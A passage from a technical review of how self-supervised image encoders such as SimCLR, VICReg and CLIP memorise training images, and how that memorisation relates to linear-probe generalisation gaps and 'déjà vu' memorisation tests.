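Even 3 points may overstate how much an encoder gains from having seen the training images during pretraining. The collection includes versions of CLIP, which learns from images and captions from the web instead of ImageNet's training set, so its encoder generalisation error should be near zero. It was usually around 2 points, perhaps because ImageNet's test images are a little harder than its training images. If so, only about 1 of the 3 points for a typical self-supervised encoder comes from pretraining on the same images.

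These figures fit the rationality gaps of 1.0 points for MoCo and 2.1 for SimCLR that Bansal and colleagues found on ImageNet without augmentation. Both gaps are smaller than the corresponding encoder errors, as expected if a wrong label does some harm. The comparison is rough because the two groups fitted their probes differently. For SimCLR with a ResNet-50, Bansal and colleagues found a total gap of 11 points, while Dubois and colleagues found about 20 for a version trained for 800 epochs (passes through the data).

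Most of that larger gap, 16 points, came from the probe's failure to generalise. Dubois and colleagues found this surprising, because the encoder is much more complex than the probe and trains on the same images. They suggest that the encoder's very large number of parameters might help it generalise, but leave the question open. A probe on 2,048 features is also larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, with about 2 million weights, more than one for every training image.

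### Encoders that remember single images

An encoder can memorise training images even when its encoder generalisation error is small. Meehan and colleagues used two encoders to guess the object in a photograph from its background. One had trained on the photograph and the other had not. They tested VICReg, a method that trains an encoder to give two copies of an image similar features. For more than 15% of the images, the encoder that had trained on the photograph was right and the other was wrong. The reverse happened for under 5%, presumably by chance. They conclude that the VICReg encoder had memorised at least 10% of its training set.

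This memorization hardly affected the usual measure of overfitting, the gap between a linear probe's training and test accuracy. Between 250 and 1,000 epochs of training, the first encoder's accuracy advantage on its most confident fifth of guesses grew from under 10 points to over 30, while the probe's gap changed by only a few points. When the training set grew from 100,000 to 500,000 images, the probe's gap fell by more than half, but the encoder's advantage stayed about the same.

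Methods with similar probe accuracy also differed widely in how much they memorised. At the projector's output, the advantage was 8 points for BYOL, 10 for SimCLR and over 30 for both VICReg and Barlow Twins. Scores were lower for the features that probes use, but Meehan and colleagues could still reconstruct some training images from those features.

*Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025) made the test practical for released models, for which nobody has a second encoder trained on different images. It replaced the second encoder with a simpler model trained to predict the object directly from the background. Released encoders memorised particular images, but less than similar encoders trained on a smaller part of the data. Memorisation may therefore be a smaller problem in the encoders people use than the high rates in the original test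 suggest.

*Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* measures memorisation by comparing two encoders, one trained on a given image and one not, on how similar their features are for two altered copies of that image. Scores range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no memorisation, and SimCLR scored 0.34 on CIFAR-10. The score kept rising during training after accuracy had levelled off. The measure is imperfect, since images that neither encoder had seen should score 0 but averaged 0.10 in one experiment.

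The paper argues that memorisation helps encoders generalise. Removing the 20,000 most memorised images from an ImageNet pretraining set reduced accuracy from 69.9% to 66.5%, while removing 20,000 random images reduced it to 67.6%. The experiment shows that the most memorised images are valuable, but it doesn't show that the encoder needs to memorise them. These images tend to be unusual, so the encoder may simply learn more from them.

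An encoder's training signal also affects which images it memorises. *Captured by Captions* (2025) applied the same measure to CLIP's image encoder and found a significantly lower score than for a self-supervised encoder with the same architecture. Only 47 of the 500 images compared for each encoder were the same. The self-supervised encoder could memorise unusual images, while CLIP could also memorise ordinary images with unusual or incorrect captions.

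An encoder can remember its training images and still have a small rationality gap because an ordinary probe uses the whole image. If a swan is visible, remembering that this patch of water belongs to a photo of a swan adds little. That memory would help much more if the task were to name the object from the background alone. VICReg's 30-point advantage on its most confident guesses suggests that the same encoder could have a large rationality gap on such a task. A small gap on ImageNet's usual task therefore reflects the task as well as the encoder, and the gap may not stay small when the label is hard to see in the image.
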